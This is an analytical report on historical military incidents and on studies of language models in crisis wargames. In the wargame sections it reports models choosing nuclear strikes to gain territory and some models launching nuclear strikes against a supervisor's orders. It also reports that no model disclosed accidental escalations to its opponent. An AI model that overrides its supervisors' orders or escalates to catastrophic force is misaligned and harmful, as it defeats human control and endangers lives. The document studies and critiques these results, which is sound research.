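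Turkey took the matter to NATO that evening, before its foreign minister had spoken to his Russian counterpart, Sergei Lavrov. Khaleej Times' *Russia rules out war with Turkey* describes their telephone call the next day as the first contact since the shooting. Lavrov then called the shooting a "planned provocation" but also said, "We do not plan to go to war with Turkey". Turkey said that it had learned the plane's nationality only from Russian announcements and did not want to escalate. Russia sent S-400 air-defence missiles to its base in Syria and armed its bombers against fighters, but it punished Turkey mainly by restricting trade and stopping package holidays. When Turkey alleged another violation in January 2016, the two governments sent letters to the Security Council. In June President Erdoğan wrote to Putin. RFE/RL's *Erdogan Expresses Regret Over Russian Pilot's Death* reports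 that his spokesman quoted the letter as saying "Excuse us" to the dead pilot's family. This fell short of an apology for the shooting, though the Kremlin suggested that it was one.

The day after the shooting, Spaulding (2015) predicted in *Russia Security Update*, a bulletin of the Institute for the Study of War, that Russia was likely to take "escalatory measures" against NATO's southern flank. Nobody can score that forecast fairly, because "escalatory measures" could mean either the missile deployment that followed or an air war, which didn't happen.

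### Missiles at Al Asad, 2020

The conflict between the United States and Iran seemed to be escalating quickly in January 2020. On 27 December a rocket had killed an American contractor in Iraq. Two days later the United States bombed the Iran-backed militia it held responsible, and on 31 December the militia's supporters broke into the US embassy compound in Baghdad. Early on 3 January an American drone killed Qasem Soleimani, one of Iran's most powerful commanders, and Iran's leaders vowed revenge (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Killing of Qasem Soleimani*, 2020). A forecaster extrapolating from these events would have predicted an attack on American troops, followed by an American attack on Iran.

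At 1:34 a.m. on 8 January, the first of 11 Iranian ballistic missiles hit Al Asad, an Iraqi air base that housed about 2,000 Americans, according to CBS News' *Who would live and who would die*. Nobody died, and the exchange ended within hours. Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, tweeted that Iran had "concluded" its response and did not seek war. Minutes later, President Trump tweeted "All is well!", according to a chronology by the United States Institute of Peace (USIP). Iran also sent word through the Swiss embassy in Tehran that it would retaliate no further, according to The Asia Business Daily's *US and Iran Reverse Crisis Through Secret Messages via Swiss Embassy*, which relays a *New York Times* report. Within hours of killing Soleimani, the White House had used the same route to warn Iran against escalation.

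It's much harder to say why the missiles killed nobody. An Iranian general said Iran had not meant to kill, while the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff said it had. General Frank McKenzie, who commanded US forces in the region, had moved about half the troops out, but only after Iran had downloaded its last satellite pictures of the day. He estimates that 100 to 150 Americans would have been killed or wounded if everyone had stayed, and he says American deaths would have brought retaliation against Iran. That estimate makes his own decision look good, but a missile did land 30 yards from an occupied guard tower, and doctors later treated 109 service members for brain injuries. If Iran was trying to avoid deaths, it still came close to causing them. Hours after the barrage, Iranian air defences shot down a Ukrainian airliner by mistake, killing all 176 people on board.

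The dispute continued. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Iran Conflict and Implications for U.S. Policy* (2020) reports that Iran-backed groups were still attacking bases with US forces in May 2020. By April 2026, the United States and Iran had fought a war, and the United States was blockading Iranian ports (Welti, *Switzerland's former ambassador to Iran*, 2026). A forecast made on 8 January 2020 of no war within 90 days was right, but a forecast of no war within seven years would have been wrong.

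### A stray missile in Pakistan, 2022

At 6:43 p.m. on 9 March 2022, Pakistani air-defence operators picked up a fast object inside India. It turned towards Pakistan and hit the ground near the town of Mian Channu at 6:50, according to the Pakistani military statement in South Asia Times' *Indian Accidental Missile Launch into Pakistan*. The object was an unarmed Indian BrahMos cruise missile, which damaged property but killed nobody. The Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar* calls this almost certainly the first time one nuclear-armed state had accidentally fired a missile at another.

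Nobody could have usefully consulted an advisor in seven minutes. A forecast was needed over the next two days, while Pakistan was choosing its response and India had said nothing in public. The Atlantic Council says that India shut down its missile systems instead of using the military hotline built for such cases, and that Pakistan came close to a retaliatory strike. Unnamed Indian sources claimed that India had informed Pakistan early on, but CASS, a Pakistani think tank, says India has never shown any proof. Someone predicting escalation at the time could have cited India's public silence and the countries' several wars, but not the planned strike, which was reported only later.

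Pakistan publicized the incident on 10 March, asked for a joint investigation and did not fire. DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022) reports that India admitted an accidental launch the next day and called it "deeply regrettable". India first blamed a technical malfunction, but its inquiry later blamed three officers for not following procedure, and the air force dismissed them. It told a court that the crew had launched with the missiles' combat connectors still plugged in, according to The Week's *Firing of Brahmos missile to Pakistan* (2024). The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation* reports that a government lawyer told the same court the launch could have led to war. He was defending a dismissal, so he had a reason to make the mistake sound serious.

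CISS, another Pakistani think tank, cites a senior Pakistani official who attributed Pakistan's restraint to the absence of any crisis between the two countries, and not necessarily to good tracking of the missile. USIP likewise judges that the same accident could have been catastrophic if it had happened during the India–Pakistan crisis of 2019.

### Two false alarms, 1983 and 1995

Soon after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported first one American missile launch and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles. The usual explanation is that the satellites mistook sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket flames.

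Historians dispute how close this came to war. In popular accounts, Petrov saved the world single-handedly. Sceptics such as Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, reply that Soviet commanders would have wanted confirmation from ground radars, which had detected nothing. The answer also depends on how much Soviet leaders feared a surprise attack that autumn, which historians also dispute.

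On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia in advance, but the notice never reached the radar crews, and President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase. Peter Pry, a former CIA analyst, considered this one of the most dangerous moments of the nuclear age. Other analysts doubt that anyone came near ordering a launch, since the rocket was soon flying away from Russia and relations with the West were good. Some suspect that Yeltsin wanted to draw attention away from the war in Chechnya. Researchers could record the incident in a dataset as a near-war or as a minor false alarm, depending on which account they followed.

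### Two crises that went further

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. Early on 7 May, India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir and called the strikes "non-escalatory". Pakistan said it had shot down five Indian aircraft. Drone attacks and shelling followed, and by 10 May each side was attacking the other's air bases. At 3:35 that afternoon, Indian time, Pakistan's director of military operations called his Indian counterpart, and they agreed to stop fighting at 5 p.m. President Trump claimed credit for the ceasefire, and India denied that the United States had mediated.

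Whether this crisis counts as an escalation depends on the question asked in April. Deaths stayed far below 1,000, the usual threshold for war, so by that measure it was contained. But if the question was whether India would strike targets inside Pakistan within 90 days, the crisis did escalate, because India struck after 15 days.

The 1967 crisis between Israel and its Arab neighbours escalated past any threshold. In April, Israeli pilots shot down six Syrian fighters. In mid-May, Soviet officials wrongly told Egypt that Israel was massing troops against Syria, and President Nasser sent his army into the Sinai desert. He then told UN peacekeepers to leave, and on 22 May he announced that he was closing the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships, which Israel had long said it would treat as grounds for war. Jordan signed a defence pact with Egypt on 30 May. On the morning of 5 June, Israeli aircraft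 destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground. The war that followed killed more than 10,000 soldiers in six days.

### What set the cases apart at the time

| Incident | Deaths in the opening event | Mobilization | Plausible accident | Contact between the governments | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hainan, 2001 | 1 | None | Yes | After about ten hours | Letter of regret |
| Su-24, 2015 | 2 | Russian air campaign next door | No | Next day | Trade penalties, later a letter |
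| US–Iran, 2020 | Soleimani and several others | US reinforcements | No | Within hours, through the Swiss | A reprisal without deaths |
| Missile, 2022 | 0 | None | Yes | Disputed | Admission and inquiry |
| India–Pakistan, 2025 | 26 | Two weeks of preparation | No | Hotline in use | Both sides claimed success |
| Egypt–Israel, 1967 | Few | Full, on both sides | No | Through third parties | None that both would accept |

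The clearest sign in the table that an incident will stay contained is that it could plausibly have been an accident. In the two such cases, nobody fired a shot afterwards. An accident makes it easier for both leaders to stop, because the injured side can accept an expression of regret without looking weak and the other side can offer one without admitting aggression. Some deliberate attacks escalated and others didn't, so the absence of a plausible accident is not a sign that war will follow.

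The number of deaths is a poor guide to which incidents escalate. The killing of Soleimani was a far greater provocation than anything that happened in mid-May 1967, yet only the 1967 crisis led to war. In the confrontation data, the chance of war rises with the number of soldiers killed, but those counts cover the whole confrontation, and an advisor on the first day has information only about the opening event.

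A working communication channel is weaker evidence that an incident will stay contained than it seems. China declined to use a 1998 agreement on maritime and air safety for its talks about the Hainan collision. India had a hotline in 2022 but apparently did not use it. In 1967 there were many intermediaries, and Egypt's vice president was due in Washington two days after the war began. An advisor that records only whether a channel exists will learn little from it. A senior official's use of a channel to say that the response is over, as Iran did in 2020, is probably better evidence, although it arrives late.

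Mobilization mattered most in 1967 because Israel had called up its reservists, who were also much of its workforce, and could not keep them under arms for long. In 2001 and 2022, both governments lost little by waiting. India in 2025 had no comparable economic deadline, but its leaders had publicly promised to punish the attackers. Iran had also promised revenge, but it found a way to keep the promise without killing Americans. Russia could retaliate against Turkey through trade. It is therefore useful for a forecaster to ask whether either government has committed itself to something that only more force can achieve, and how long it can wait.

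A larger sample supports one other feature, the use of proxies, which are armed groups that act for a state. *Key Factors in Crisis Escalation*, by Murauskaite, analyses 360 entries for states in crisis from 1963 to 2015. Of the 81 crises that proxies began, 71 opened with violence, and states were more likely to respond violently to a proxy than to another state, even when the proxy's first act was peaceful. Iraq in December 2019 fits this pattern, as does Kashmir in 2025 if India was right about who sent the gunmen. But these findings are about violence, and most violent crises end short of war.

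The exits in the table's last column should be trusted least, because a face-saving exit is easy to find once a crisis has ended. In the first week of April 2001, what became the exit was still a quarrel over the word "apology", and a pessimist could have listed it as an obstacle. To use exits as evidence, researchers need to record them from documents written at the time, without knowing how the crisis ended. Six hand-picked cases can suggest which features to measure but cannot show how much weight each one deserves.

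### Restraint or luck

One reading of this record is that leaders usually restrain themselves. The historian Marc Trachtenberg has made the fullest case for it, in *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (1991) and *The "Accidental War" Question* (2000). He argues that the statesmen of 1914 ordered general mobilization knowing that it meant war, even though the First World War is the standard example of a war that nobody chose. On this view, an accident gives governments an occasion for war, but they still have to decide to fight, and they seldom do so unless they already have a reason.

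After each of the four contained incidents, both governments had more violent options and chose milder ones. Stanford's CISAC carries a commentary on the 2022 missile that sums it up as "Cool heads prevailed". The 1967 war also followed a deliberate choice, since Israel's cabinet debated for two weeks and then voted to attack.

The political scientist Scott Sagan reads near-accidents differently. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he examined American records and found that safeguards themselves could create danger. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, a wiring fault turned the alarm into an order to launch nuclear-armed interceptors. An officer stopped the planes by driving onto the runway with his lights flashing. The president did not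 know what was happening and played no part in stopping it. Sagan writes in the book that "Things that have never happened before happen all the time in history", a line that The Quint's *BrahMos 'Misfire'* quotes about the 2022 launch.

In *The Unbearable Lightness of Luck* (2017), Benoît Pelopidas, who studies nuclear crises, argues that scholars credit leaders with more control over these crises than they had. Some outcomes depended on things that leaders neither knew about nor controlled, such as a subordinate who disobeyed or a machine that failed at the right moment. If so, the risk of escalation is higher than a run of contained crises suggests.

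These readings conflict less than they seem to, because the risk of escalation depends heavily on when an accident happens. The Pakistani official's remark is evidence that restraint holds in calm periods but is unreliable in a crisis. If two rivals spent two weeks of each year in acute crisis and accidents happened at random times, about 4% of stray missiles would be launched during a crisis. The real figure is probably higher, since forces on alert handle more live weapons and tired people make more mistakes. An advisor should therefore treat the same accident very differently depending on what else is happening at the time.

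Because luck affects whether an incident escalates, a single outcome also proves little about a forecast. If an advisor had put the chance of a US–Iran war at 30% on 7 January 2020, the absence of a war would not have shown that the figure was wrong, and McKenzie's account suggests that it was defensible. But if an advisor gives 30% to each of a hundred separate incidents and only two escalate, its probabilities were too high, because luck can't plausibly explain so large a gap.

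### What survivors can count

Another problem with the record of nuclear crises is that a large enough nuclear war might leave no historians. If so, any historian would find a past without such a war, no matter how dangerous that past had been.

Suppose 200 worlds each go through 20 nuclear crises. In half of them, each crisis has a 1% chance of ending in a war that kills everyone, and in the other half the chance is 10%. About 82 of the 100 safer worlds survive all 20 crises (0.99^20 ≈ 0.82), but only about 12 of the 100 more dangerous ones do. Historians in all 94 surviving worlds count 20 crises and no nuclear wars, even though the risk per crisis was ten times higher in 12 of those worlds.

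Philosophers disagree about what a historian in such a world should conclude. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argue in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that observers will tend to underestimate the risk of disasters that would have prevented them from existing. Teruji Thomas replies in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that the supposed effect rests on a mistake and that survival is evidence of safety. The example somewhat supports Thomas. Of the 94 surviving worlds, 82 are of the safer kind, so a historian who started with even odds could reasonably move to about 87% for living in one. Even so, zero wars in 20 crises does not come close to showing that the risk is zero.

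None of this affects most of what an advisor will forecast, because plenty of historians survive border wars and would survive a nuclear exchange that destroyed two cities. Selection in the sources is a more common problem, since the people who describe a narrow escape are often those who take credit for it. Welti, for instance, credits Switzerland's back channel with containing the 2020 crisis, though he had left the post by then and says he can "only assume" that encrypted messages reached Iran's foreign ministry through the Swiss embassy.

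### Choosing cases by rule

The incidents in this section are well documented, but they would make a poor test set for an advisor. The first four were chosen because they ended quietly and the last two because they did not, so the share that escalated reflects an author's choice. Famous cases also tend to be extreme, because people remember incidents that ended in war or came close to it. And a language model was probably trained on many accounts of these cases, so it may reproduce the known outcome instead of forecasting it.

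A better method is to choose incidents by a fixed rule that uses only what people knew at the start. The rule might include every incident between 1990 and 2021 in which one state's forces fired on, collided with or detained another's. Someone who does not know the outcomes should apply it. The International Crisis Behavior Project's *ICB Data Viewer* is a convenient starting list because users can filter its crises by state, period and long-running conflict. It should not be the only list, because Iakhnis and James classed the Hainan collision as a near crisis, and a test drawn only from full crises would leave out one of the best examples of containment. Coastguard logs and military records of interceptions could supply less dramatic incidents that no historian has written about.

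The testers should also fix the outcome and the deadline before they look at any case, because the fighting of May 2025 counts as a success for peace or a failure depending on the level of escalation they name. They need a rule for linked events too. The International Crisis Group counts three occasions in 2019 and 2020 when the United States and Iran came to the brink of war, and treating these as independent cases would exaggerate how much evidence there is.

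A random sample of 200 confrontations from Gibler and Miller's list would include only eight to ten that killed 1,000 or more soldiers, too few to show whether an advisor misses wars. Testers can instead include every war and a random sample of the other confrontations, as long as they record what fraction of each group they took so that they can restore the true proportions when scoring.

For each case, the testers should then choose a moment, such as 24 hours after the first public report, and give the advisor only documents that existed by then. Any summary they write must avoid hindsight. A briefing on 1 June 1967 would reveal the outcome if it mentioned the Six-Day War, and so would one that described Powell's letter of 4 April 2001 as a turning point.

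## What language models do in crisis wargames

Much of the research on language models and war uses wargames, in which a model decides what a state does next instead of forecasting what other states will do. Researchers describe a crisis, offer the model a set of moves and count how often it picks the violent ones. In one tournament, nearly every game reached the level of a nuclear strike. In another exercise, a model playing Russia stayed so calm that experts found it unconvincing. The results differ largely because of how researchers built the games and what they counted, and none of the counts is an estimate of the chance of war.

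### Eight invented nations

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put copies of one language model in charge of eight invented nations. They based the nations loosely on real ones, named them after colours and gave some of them conflicting goals. On each of 14 simulated days, a nation could send messages and take up to three other actions. The full list had 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear attack. A second model described the consequences before the next day began. In the prompts, the researchers wrote that actions would have real-world consequences and never mentioned a simulation.

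The researchers ran ten simulations for each model from each of three starting points: one neutral, one after an invasion and one after a cyberattack. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 Chat had been through the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. The fifth model, GPT-4-Base, was a version of GPT-4 without that training.

Each action earned points, from −2 for a conciliatory one to 60 for a nuclear one, and a nation's escalation score was its total for the day. Every model's average was above zero after the first day, and none fell significantly over the two weeks. GPT-3.5 rose the most, from about 10 to 26 in the neutral scenario. Most of the other increases were small enough to be due to chance.

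The score partly reflects how many actions a model took. In the neutral scenario, GPT-4 averaged 9.8 and took no violent actions, while Llama 2 averaged 4.4 even though 2.6% of its actions were violent. Judging by the published counts, GPT-4 took about three times as many actions, so its milder ones added up to a higher score. A ministry that compared models by this score alone could reject the less violent one.

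In the neutral scenario, GPT-3.5 chose a nuclear attack in only 0.21% of its actions, but its eight nations took nearly 600 actions per simulation, so it averaged 1.2 nuclear attacks per simulation. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never chose one in any scenario. GPT-4-Base chose one in about 7% of its actions, or roughly 20 times per simulation.

All five models are now obsolete. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study that produced similar results with 12 newer models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and o1. Some models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and stronger reasoning did not prevent this.

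### Experts and models in the same crisis

Rivera and colleagues say that people in similar games tend to be more cautious, but their own games had no human players. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave the same crisis to 214 national security experts in 48 teams and to teams simulated by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, running 80 simulated games for each set-up. They built the simulated players from the ages, experience and other background details of the first 107 experts.

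The players advised the US president in a fictional 2026 crisis in which Chinese militia boats gathered around an American aircraft carrier group near the Taiwan Strait. In the first move, they recommended when US forces could fire and how far to trust a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, they chose a response after the president had used the weapon, whatever they had advised, and it had misfired and caused Chinese casualties. Across the two moves they had 21 possible actions, including diplomacy, sanctions, cyberattacks and military strikes.

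GPT-3.5 and the experts showed no statistically significant difference in how often they chose 16 of the 21 actions. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. With only 48 human teams, the study could have missed some real differences, so these counts probably overstate how closely the models matched the experts. Both people and models changed their response depending on whether China was trying to escalate or to preserve the status quo.

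The models' choices were not always more aggressive than the experts'. All three models were more likely than the experts to order troops to hold fire unless fired upon. However, GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the new weapon select targets automatically, which doesn't seem cautious. After the misfire, all three preferred to increase defence production. GPT-3.5 was more likely than the experts to call up civilian reserves, and GPT-4o was more likely to order clandestine operations.

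The briefing listed three presidential priorities: protect American troops, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, in that order. With this list included, GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often, and GPT-4 chose the hold-fire options less often. Both models may have given most weight to the first priority. Adding "avoid escalation" to the end of a list of goals may not make a model's advice milder.

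The models also failed to represent different kinds of people. Describing every player as a pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath did not significantly change the models' actions. When a model wrote out a team's discussion, the players agreed in what Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". A user who asks one model to play a cautious adviser and then a hawkish one may therefore get the same recommendation twice and mistake it for a consensus.

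### Three models in 21 nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, ran the tournament that produced the most alarming headlines. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. Payne modelled the two states on the Cold War superpowers of about 1960. One had better technology and 1,944 nuclear warheads, while the other had 347 warheads and a much larger army.

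On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. Payne assigned each a value between −95 and 1,000 but showed the models only the descriptions. All-out conventional war had a value of 100, announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration 125, and a limited nuclear strike 450.

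The side that chose the higher-valued action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game outright. In nine games, the models were told only that play would stop after 40 turns. The other twelve games had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, when the side with more territory won.

Payne also added accidents. Whenever a side chose an action worth 125 or more, the software had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident knew about it. Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games.

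Payne reports how often each model reached four levels of escalation. Each model played 14 sides, because a game against itself counts twice, so the percentages convert into these counts:

| Model | Nuclear signalling or higher | Limited nuclear strike or higher | Threat to destroy cities or higher | Full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 of 14 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14 of 14 | 11 | 4 | 1 |
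| GPT-5.2 | 13 of 14 | 9 | 5 | 2, both by accident |
| All sides | 41 of 42 | 32 | 18 | 3 |

Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model ever chose one. The mildest action any model chose was to return all forces to their starting positions, which accounted for about 7% of choices.

GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most between games without a deadline and games with one. Without a deadline, it reached the level of a nuclear strike in one of six attempts and lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, it reached that level in all eight attempts and won six. On the last turn of a contest over mineral rights, GPT-5.2 was behind on territory. It wrote in its reasoning that the alternative to nuclear use was "certain strategic defeat", then launched a limited strike and won.

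Payne attributes the change mainly to time pressure but acknowledges that the deadline games also had different scenarios. In two of them, the briefing described an imminent nuclear attack or the overthrow of the government, which could explain the escalation even without a deadline. The contest over minerals is better evidence for Payne's view because survival was not at stake, but GPT-5.2 played only two such games.

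When an accident made a model's action more escalatory than the model had chosen, Payne told it privately and prompted it to consider telling its opponent. No model told its opponent that an escalation was unintended, and opponents treated accidents as deliberate aggression. In the collision near Hainan in 2001 and the stray Indian missile in 2022, calling the event an accident gave both governments a way to stop. An advisor that never suggested this would have left out one of the most useful options in either crisis.

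### What the 95% figure means

Payne's paper says in one passage that both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 95% of games and that tactical nuclear use was "less common", but a later passage says that tactical nuclear use occurred in 95% of games. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) repeats the signalling figure in its headline and the tactical use figure in a quotation from Payne. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported only that the models used nuclear weapons in 95% of games.

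Appendix H, which gives extended results, repeats neither figure, but the counts by model reconcile them. Of the 42 sides, 41 engaged in nuclear signalling, so both sides did in 20 of the 21 games, or 95%. Only 32 sides reached the level of a nuclear strike, but the second figure counts a game if either side did, which also happened in 20 games. In the remaining game, GPT-5.2 against itself, neither side went beyond signalling in 40 turns.

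"Tactical nuclear use" is still a misleading name for the second figure. Payne's category includes every action worth 450 or more, and two of those, at 850 and 950, are threats to destroy cities. The paper mentions three times when a side made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If nobody used one later in those games, nuclear weapons were used in as few as 17 of the 21 games, or 81%. The category also includes actions that reached that level only by accident. More accurately, in 95% of games one or both sides took an action, intended or not, that ranked at least as high as a limited nuclear strike.

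Full nuclear war was much rarer, and most cases were accidental. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the software raised its chosen actions from 950 and 725 to 1,000. A post on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, criticizes Payne for including these moves in the models' totals. The objection is fair, since accidents that can only escalate will make any player look more aggressive. But it does not account for the main result, because even GPT-5.2's intended actions were extreme.

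According to the same post, actions worth 450 or more made up at most 11% of any model's choices. This is compatible with the 95% figure because each game gave the models many chances to escalate. Payne's games averaged about 31 actions across both sides. If each action had an independent 10% chance of reaching the level of a nuclear strike, about 96% of games would include at least one such action (1 − 0.9^31 ≈ 0.96). The actions were not independent, since each side responded to the other, so the calculation only illustrates how a fairly uncommon choice can appear in almost every game.

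### One decision at a time

The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark found much less nuclear use. In each of its 76 escalation scenarios, a model makes one decision on behalf of a nuclear-armed state, choosing between no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, and a threat or use of nuclear force. Jensen and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and four Chinese models: DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, GLM-4.7 and Qwen3.

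The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in between 8% (ERNIE) and 23% (GLM) of their answers. Almost all of these answers were threats. Gemini chose nuclear use most often, but in under 2% of its answers, and Claude never chose it. Gemini was also the most likely to choose no escalation, which it did in 58% of its answers.

GPT-5.2 took part in both this test and Payne's tournament, so differences between models cannot fully explain the contrast. Part of it comes from how the researchers counted, because a 2% chance of nuclear use on each decision would produce at least one use in nearly half of all 31-decision games. The rest must come from differences in the situations and the rules, since a benchmark question has no opponent, no territory to win and no final turn.

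The identity of the state affected the models' decisions more than wording that raised the stakes. Averaged across models, the rate of nuclear threats and use was 31% when North Korea was making the decision, 20% for Pakistan and about 10% for the United States, in otherwise identical scenarios. Some of this variation may be sensible, because states have different nuclear doctrines, and Pakistan openly threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. Adding sentences that said the state's survival was at risk and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike increased the rate by eight percentage points for DeepSeek and by about four for GPT and GLM, but had no significant effect on the other five models.

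The models tend to change their answers between runs, which accounts for much of DeepSeek's high rate of nuclear answers. Of those answers, 78% came from prompts to which it gave a non-nuclear answer on another run. According to Jensen and colleagues, Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English.

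The benchmark cannot show whether 8% or 23% is too high, because it has no correct answers and the researchers did not put the questions to people. Generals might have threatened nuclear force more often than GLM, or hardly at all. The fixed options also leave out much of what a real adviser would suggest, such as consulting an ally or asking for more information. In a small sample of prompts that let models reject all the options, they did so in 12 of 64 escalation answers, usually proposing a combination of the existing options or attaching conditions to one.

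### Games in which models held back

The National Security Institute at George Mason University ran one game in November 2025 with an off-the-shelf model that its report calls "ChatGPT 4.0". The model played Russia against 15 NATO defence attachés and other senior military representatives (Wolfe, 2026, *Playing the Adversary*). In the scenario, Russia had anchored a drilling platform in Norwegian waters near Svalbard under naval escort. The game's five turns covered about 24 hours.

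When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coastguard ships, complained to the UN Security Council and banned exports of Arctic crude oil. It also released staged footage showing Norway as the aggressor. It kept up the pressure but never made a nuclear threat. The attachés and outside specialists on Russia recognized many of the tactics, but some thought the model too measured to pass for the Kremlin, which is more volatile and more willing to take risks.

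One likely reason for this restraint, according to Wolfe, is that the instructions penalized escalation based on the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. The model may have been following the scoring system, and the models in Payne's games may have done the same when they escalated to gain territory. A single game also cannot show how often the same model would make a nuclear threat if the game were repeated many times.

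In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, report that their AI players avoided war over a border dispute in two versions of a wargame. In a third version, the analysts told one side to settle the same dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, so the result justifies a larger experiment more than it supports a conclusion about models in general.

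The Heritage Foundation (2026) reached a less alarming conclusion than Payne, that nuclear use within a region would not automatically lead to an all-out exchange. It held an exercise with human players and then ran further simulations with a language model. The model had been trained on data from the exercise, so its agreement with the human players adds little independent evidence.

### How closely models match human choices

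*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) compared six models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3, Grok 4.1, Mistral 3 and Qwen 3.5-Plus) with groups of students in the United States. It used four simulations that instructors had written for teaching, about the Arctic, the Middle East, a wildfire, and the United States, China and Taiwan. Each group represented a government or organization and made one economic, one security and one political choice per round, with three to six options for each. The wildfire simulation had one round and the others had two.

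In the first round, the models made the same choice as the students between 25% and 54% of the time. Gemini and Claude matched the students most often, and Grok least often. In the second round, agreement fell to between 16% and 33%. A player choosing at random would match the students 33% of the time with three options and 17% with six, so the models were then doing about as well as random guessing. The second round included only 45 decisions, so its best result is uncertain by roughly 14 percentage points either way.

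Agreement of 33% does not by itself show that the models played badly. Each decision was compared with the choice of a single group of students, and another group might have chosen differently. To judge whether 33% is poor, we would need to know how often two groups of students agree with each other. The students also learned about these conflicts from a short presentation, so a model that matched them would not necessarily match diplomats or officers.

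Both the models and the students chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first. The models' increases were statistically significant, and the students fell in the middle of the range. Rising severity over the course of a game is therefore not unique to language models. It may come from the story the instructors wrote, or from how both people and models responded to what happened in the first round.

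The developers have since replaced the versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini used in all these studies, and the published results give little basis for predicting how the newer versions would behave. Rivera and colleagues found GPT-4 much less violent than GPT-3.5, but Lamparth and colleagues found that GPT-4 resembled human experts less than GPT-3.5 did. Payne's games with GPT-5.2 were more violent than Rivera's with GPT-4, but they were also about nuclear crises from the first turn. Researchers would have to run old and new versions through the same game to learn whether models are becoming less violent.

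### Why a rate in a game is not a forecast error

Because a move in a wargame is not a forecast, no real outcome can show it to be wrong. It is also a mistake to subtract the historical rate of war from the rate in a game and call the difference the model's bias, because the two rates usually describe different things:

| Study | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues, GPT-3.5, neutral scenario | Actions by eight nations over 14 days | 0.21% nuclear, or 1.2 per game |
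| Jensen and colleagues | Answers to single questions | 8–23% nuclear threat or use, under 2% use |
| Payne | Games | 95% with an action ranked at or above a limited nuclear strike |
| Payne | Actions by each model | At most 11% at that level |
| Wolfe | One game of five turns | No nuclear threats |

Most of these games also begin well into a crisis, because a game about an uneventful patrol would teach its players little. About 5% of recorded confrontations since 1816 went on to kill 1,000 or more soldiers, but among those that had already killed more than 100, about half did. A game that opened with more than 100 soldiers already dead and ended in war half the time would therefore match the historical record, even though its rate was ten times the overall average.

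Some scenarios have no historical equivalent to supply a base rate. In one of Payne's, each side learns that the other is preparing a massive nuclear strike, and the briefing states that "Failure to act preemptively means certain destruction." Because that is true within the game, striking first is arguably a correct reading of the briefing. It would be worrying if a model treated a real intelligence report as equally certain, but the game does not test that.

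Human players are a better comparison for the models than history is, but League and Dawson write that wargames push people towards action in a way that real life does not. Players come to make decisions, the game ends in an afternoon and nobody dies. A team that does nothing for three turns may feel that it has wasted everyone's time, whereas a cabinet can spend a week doing very little, as the American and Chinese governments largely did while they negotiated over the Hainan collision.

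Payne did not test people, and neither did Rivera or Jensen and their colleagues, so their studies don't show how often human teams would reach the level of a nuclear strike in the same games. The models in Payne's game did so in 95% of games. If human teams did so in 70%, the models would be 25 points above the human rate, and the 70% would mostly reflect the scenarios and rules. If human teams did so in only 5%, the models would be the obvious cause of the high rate.

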